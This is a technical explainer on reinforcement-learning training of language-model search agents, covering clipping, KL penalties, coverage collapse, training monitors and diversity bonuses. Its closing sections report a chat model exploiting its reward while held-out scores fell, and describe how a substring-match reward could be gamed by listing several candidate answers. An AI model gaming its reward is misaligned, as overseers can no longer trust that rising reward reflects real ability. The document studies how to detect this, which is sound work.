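In a single 7B run, turn-level ratios alone made the gradient norm much smaller but did not make training stable. Success still dropped sharply at times, and the drops coincided with gradient norms of about 1,000 to 2,000. The method's other change is therefore to divide the turn-level gradient by the norm of its clipping bias:

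g_turn / max(‖C‖, 1)

where C is the clipping bias. A batch with a norm of 0.5 keeps its full gradient, and one with a norm of 20 keeps a twentieth of it. The minimum of 1 in the denominator ensures that the division never enlarges an update. With an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size, the division would mainly weaken batches whose clipping bias is unusually large. An ordinary cap on the gradient norm would also restrain such batches, and the published comparisons don't test whether the clipping bias works better than a tighter cap.

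Averaged over three trials, the 7B agent with both changes kept improving on Natural Questions and HotpotQA without collapsing. It also stayed stable with four gradient steps per batch, a setting that made ordinary PPO less stable. This supports the view that staleness contributes to collapse, but it can't explain why Jin and colleagues' runs stayed stable.

Li and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026. They renamed the method SO-PPO, merged the first two terms of the gradient split, and added SO-GRPO, which applies the scaling to GRPO but keeps token-level ratios. Both versions of the paper report a test on medical questions, with agents built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that search Wikipedia. The table shows average accuracy over five benchmarks.

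| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, no search or training | 48.01% |
| Search without training | 10.22% |
| Jin and colleagues' PPO method | 45.37% |
| ST-PPO, first version of the paper | 49.90% |
| SO-PPO, revised version | 53.88% |
| SO-GRPO, revised version | 55.34% |

The lead over ordinary PPO grew from 4.5 to 8.5 points between the two versions while the PPO score stayed the same, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Ordinary PPO is also a weak baseline here, because it scored below the same model reasoning without search or training. The scores come from step 150, long before the 7B run failed, so they provide little evidence about late collapse.

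### Stable training with little learning

Search agents trained with group baselines also collapse. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *DSPO*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions that Jin and colleagues used, but with a simpler search engine that matches keywords. Their method combines GSPO's whole-response ratio with a filter that keeps only groups containing both successes and failures, and it continues sampling until such groups fill the batch.

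| Method | Ratio | Filter | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSPO | whole response | yes | rises steadily | 0.531 |
| DAPO-like variant | token | yes | collapses early | 0.406 |
| GRPO | token | no | collapses early | 0.377 |
| GSPO-like variant | whole response | no | stable, levels off early | 0.313 |

Both token-level runs collapsed and both whole-response runs stayed stable, which supports the argument for coarser ratios. But the stable run without the filter scored lowest, even below the collapsed runs, so a smooth reward curve may only mean that the agent is learning very little.

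The filter removes only groups whose advantages are all zero, so it doesn't distort the log the way keeping the best of several attempts does. But it increases the number of searches. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the software has to run about three groups of four attempts for each group it keeps.

GSPO uses whole-response ratios, but it still collapsed along with GRPO in Li and colleagues' comparison on Natural Questions, where only SO-GRPO stayed stable. Gu and colleagues don't show a training curve for PPO, so their results can't settle the original conflict about it.

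### What to monitor

Some warning signs appeared in the failed PPO run before its success rate fell. Saving checkpoints is the simplest protection, because it lets a trainer go back to the last stable version. A trainer who monitors several quantities at once can tell sooner when to go back.

| Quantity | Warning sign | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Share of valid search calls | sudden fall | the output format is breaking down |
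| Variance of the advantages | sudden rise | the critic's predictions have become unreliable |
| Critic's explained variance, measured on observed rewards | fall | the critic lags behind the policy |
| Gradient norm | spikes far above its usual level | a few tokens or batches dominate the updates |
| Distribution of ratios | growing tail far from 1 | the data are too stale, or the two programs disagree |
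| Norm of the clipping bias | steady rise | clipping is discarding more and more of the gradient |
| KL divergence from the starting model | steady or sudden rise | small changes are adding up |
| Success on repeated attempts at hard questions | fall while average reward rises | the agent is losing rare but useful solutions |
| Accuracy under a different grader | fall while reward rises | the agent is exploiting the reward |

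The clip fraction is worth recording too, but a low value is weak reassurance, as VAPO's collapse in asynchronous training showed.

Response length is also hard to interpret because it can change greatly during a successful run. In Jin and colleagues' 7B run, responses became much shorter over the first 100 steps as the base model dropped filler words. They then grew longer because the agent had learned to search more often, and the reward rose at the same time. Counting valid searches helps to distinguish useful growth from rambling.

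### How small steps add up

A policy can also change greatly without any sudden failure, because the clip range applies only to the change made on one batch. Suppose a search agent has a 0.001 probability of starting a query with a certain word, and each of 25 training rounds multiplies that probability by 1.2. The probability ends at about 0.095, roughly 95 times its starting value, although the ratio never exceeded 1.2 in any round.

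Comparing only neighbouring policies hides this drift. If all other words keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence between the last two policies in the example is about 0.0016. The divergence between the first and last policies is about 0.35, more than 200 times as large. Narrowing the clip range slows the drift but doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total.

Trainers often want drift. An agent that has learned to search must differ a lot from the model it started as, and that model may rarely have produced the useful first word of a query. But drift can also make a bad habit more common, or erase an ability that the training reward doesn't measure.

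### The KL penalty to a reference model

The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training then maximises

E[R] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where R is the reward of a run and β sets the strength of the penalty. In PPO, trainers usually place the penalty inside the reward, so each token earns

r_t − β ln( π(a_t | s_t) / π_ref(a_t | s_t) )

GRPO instead adds the KL divergence to the training objective as a separate term. Jin and colleagues used both placements, one for each algorithm, and left retrieved text out of the KL term.

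A KL penalty included in the reward becomes part of the advantage. With λ = 1, an early token's advantage includes the penalties on all later tokens, so the agent can learn to avoid a query that leads it into unusual text. But when PPO clips a token, it removes that token's gradient from the objective, including the penalty's contribution. A separate KL term outside the clipped objective can still pull the token's probability back towards the reference model's.

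Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues both used β = 0.001. At that value, the word whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.095 would incur a penalty of only 0.0046, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The log-ratios of a whole run would have to add up to 1,000 to cancel that reward, so it isn't surprising that the penalty didn't prevent the collapse in Li and colleagues' runs.

A stronger penalty lowers the highest success rate the agent can reach. For a reward of 0 or 1, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of success by e^(1/β). The table applies this to a question that the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time.

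| β | Highest success rate under the best penalised policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% |

The trainer also has to store the reference model and run every response through it.

### Coverage collapse

The penalty might seem to guarantee at least that the agent keeps the good solutions its starting model already had. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, proved that it doesn't. They measure a model's coverage by the expected number of attempts it needs to produce one of the best possible responses, averaged over questions:

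C = E[ 1 / π(best responses | question) ]

A lower C is better. The theorem concerns REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient, on a constructed problem with a single question. The starting model needs at most six attempts on average, so sampling several responses and keeping the best would easily solve the problem. But REINFORCE first makes the best response extremely rare, although the expected reward rises throughout. To get within ε of the highest possible reward, it passes through a policy whose C is exponentially large in 1/√ε, and the number of updates it needs is at least proportional to that C. The result holds for any strength of KL penalty to the starting model, and it holds for exact gradients, so noise is not the cause.

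A small invented example shows how reward can rise while coverage falls. The model gives the best response, with reward 1, with probability 0.17, and a nearly as good one, with reward 0.95, with probability 0.6. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many wrong responses with reward 0. Each response has its own parameter, and the policy gradient changes that parameter in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. Because the nearly best response is more common, its parameter grows faster, and the probability of the best response falls.

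| Updates at a learning rate of 1 | Probability of the best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.85 |

A KL penalty to the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. In Huang and colleagues' construction, a penalty that weak strongly constrains the policy only after coverage has become exponentially worse.

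The proof applies less directly to a search agent with an exact-match reward. When the reward on a single question is either 0 or 1, the probability of a best response equals the expected reward, so one can't fall while the other rises. The single-question collapse requires graded rewards, such as partial credit or bonuses for useful searches.

With many questions, coverage can get worse even under exact match. Suppose training changes an agent's success rates on two questions from 50% each to 90% and 20%. The average success rate rises from 50% to 55%, but the expected number of attempts needed for a correct answer, averaged over the two questions, rises from 2 to about 3.1. Success on hard questions is therefore also worth monitoring.

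### Resetting the reference

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the reference model with the latest policy at regular intervals and keep the KL penalty strong. Each round improves the agent modestly, and the gains accumulate. In the 20% example with β = 1, a fixed reference limits the agent to 40% success. If the reference is reset after each round and every round is solved exactly, success reaches 40% after one round, 65% after two and 93% after four.

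They prove that after T rounds the policy's expected reward is within

β log(2C) / T

of the highest possible, where C is the starting model's coverage. For most questions, every policy along the way also keeps at least half of the starting model's chance of producing a best response. In a simulation based on their construction, with a reset every 100 steps, training avoided the long plateau of ordinary REINFORCE.

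The guarantee requires each round to come very close to its exact solution. With C = 6 and β = 1, getting within 0.01 of the highest reward takes 249 rounds, and the KL divergence from the exact solution must stay below about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in every round. A language-model trainer couldn't check whether the divergence is that small. The theory also treats a whole response as a single action and uses observed rewards instead of a critic, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads search results between turns.

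Clipping plays a smaller part in the proof than its reputation suggests. Huang and colleagues analyse one version of PPO without clipping and show that, for a simple class of policies, the strong KL penalty alone keeps the ratios under control. For more complicated policies, clipping helps by limiting how much a few large ratios can distort a batch, so the required batch size depends on the clip range. Their clip range is also much wider than PPO's. With their standard penalty, the ratio for a whole response can lie between about 0.14 and 7.4. They describe clipping as a complement to the penalty, whereas the original PPO paper introduced it as a replacement.

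DeepSeek's training procedures already reset the reference model, according to Huang and colleagues. ProRL, which presents a method for long reinforcement-learning runs, reports that the penalty for moving away from a fixed reference could dominate the objective and slow learning, and it adopts resets for that reason.

A fixed reference limits how far the agent can move from its starting model for any reason, including a mistake in the reward. After a reset, the penalty no longer counts earlier changes. The theory doesn't address this drawback because it assumes the reward is correct. A trainer who resets the reference therefore needs another check on cumulative drift, such as the KL divergence from the original model or a broad set of tests.

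### One strategy or several

An agent can lose variety even among equally good responses. If it uses one route to the answer slightly more often than the others, training may reinforce that route until the agent rarely tries anything else. This doesn't affect the reward until that route stops working.

Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, tested whether training for variety makes an agent more adaptable. Their 7B agent performed household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. They recorded features of each attempt, such as the locations the agent visited, and gave extra advantage to attempts that differed from others in the same group, meaning attempts at the same task. The extra advantage has to vary within the group, because the trainer subtracts the group's average, which would cancel any amount that every attempt shared.

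The table shows the effect of increasing the bonus for visiting different places. Variety is the average distance between successful attempts.

| Weight of the bonus | Success rate | Variety of locations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.6% | 0.086 |
| 0.1 | 92.1% | 0.094 |
| 0.3 | 90.5% | 0.132 |
| 0.5 | 90.0% | 0.136 |

Penalising repeated words during generation barely changed this measure, so varying an agent's wording does little to vary its behaviour. On tasks with more than one confirmed solution, the agents trained for variety did better when something blocked the usual route. Their success rate was 8.3 percentage points higher when a user restricted which locations they could use, and 7.5 points higher when the environment changed.

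Fu and colleagues compared trained agents with each other but didn't measure variety before and after training, so their results don't show how much variety training had removed. The results do show that variety is useful and that agents trained with the ordinary reward could have more of it. A document-search agent might benefit similarly if the source it used most became unavailable, but they didn't test this.

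### A steady run with a flawed reward

Limiting how much the policy changes does not ensure that the reward is worth maximising. Later checkpoints of the 4B chat model trained with DPPO, described earlier, earned more reward but did worse on a separate test. Without that test, the researchers would have seen only the rising reward. DPPO's limit is closer to a true trust region than PPO's clip, but the model still exploited the reward.

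Search agents can have a similar problem with much simpler rewards. In the *ClueFlow* tests, the agent with bonuses for finding pages and answering was less accurate than the one without them, despite a narrow clip range.

The exact wording of a reward rule matters too. Gu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to any final answer that contained the reference text. For their question about who is next in line if something happens to the president, the reference answer is "vice president", so an agent could earn full reward by listing the vice president, the speaker of the House and the secretary of state. There is no evidence that their agent did this, and in the run they print for this question it gave only the correct answer.

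To check for reward hacking, they tracked accuracy on seven benchmarks during training, and it rose along with the reward. But they mainly measured accuracy with the same substring match they used for the reward. The rise in accuracy shows that the agent had learned more than the answers to its training questions, but it wouldn't expose an agent that had learned to list several candidates, because the substring match accepts any list that contains the right answer. Regrading a sample of answers with exact match, or having a person read them, would be a better test.
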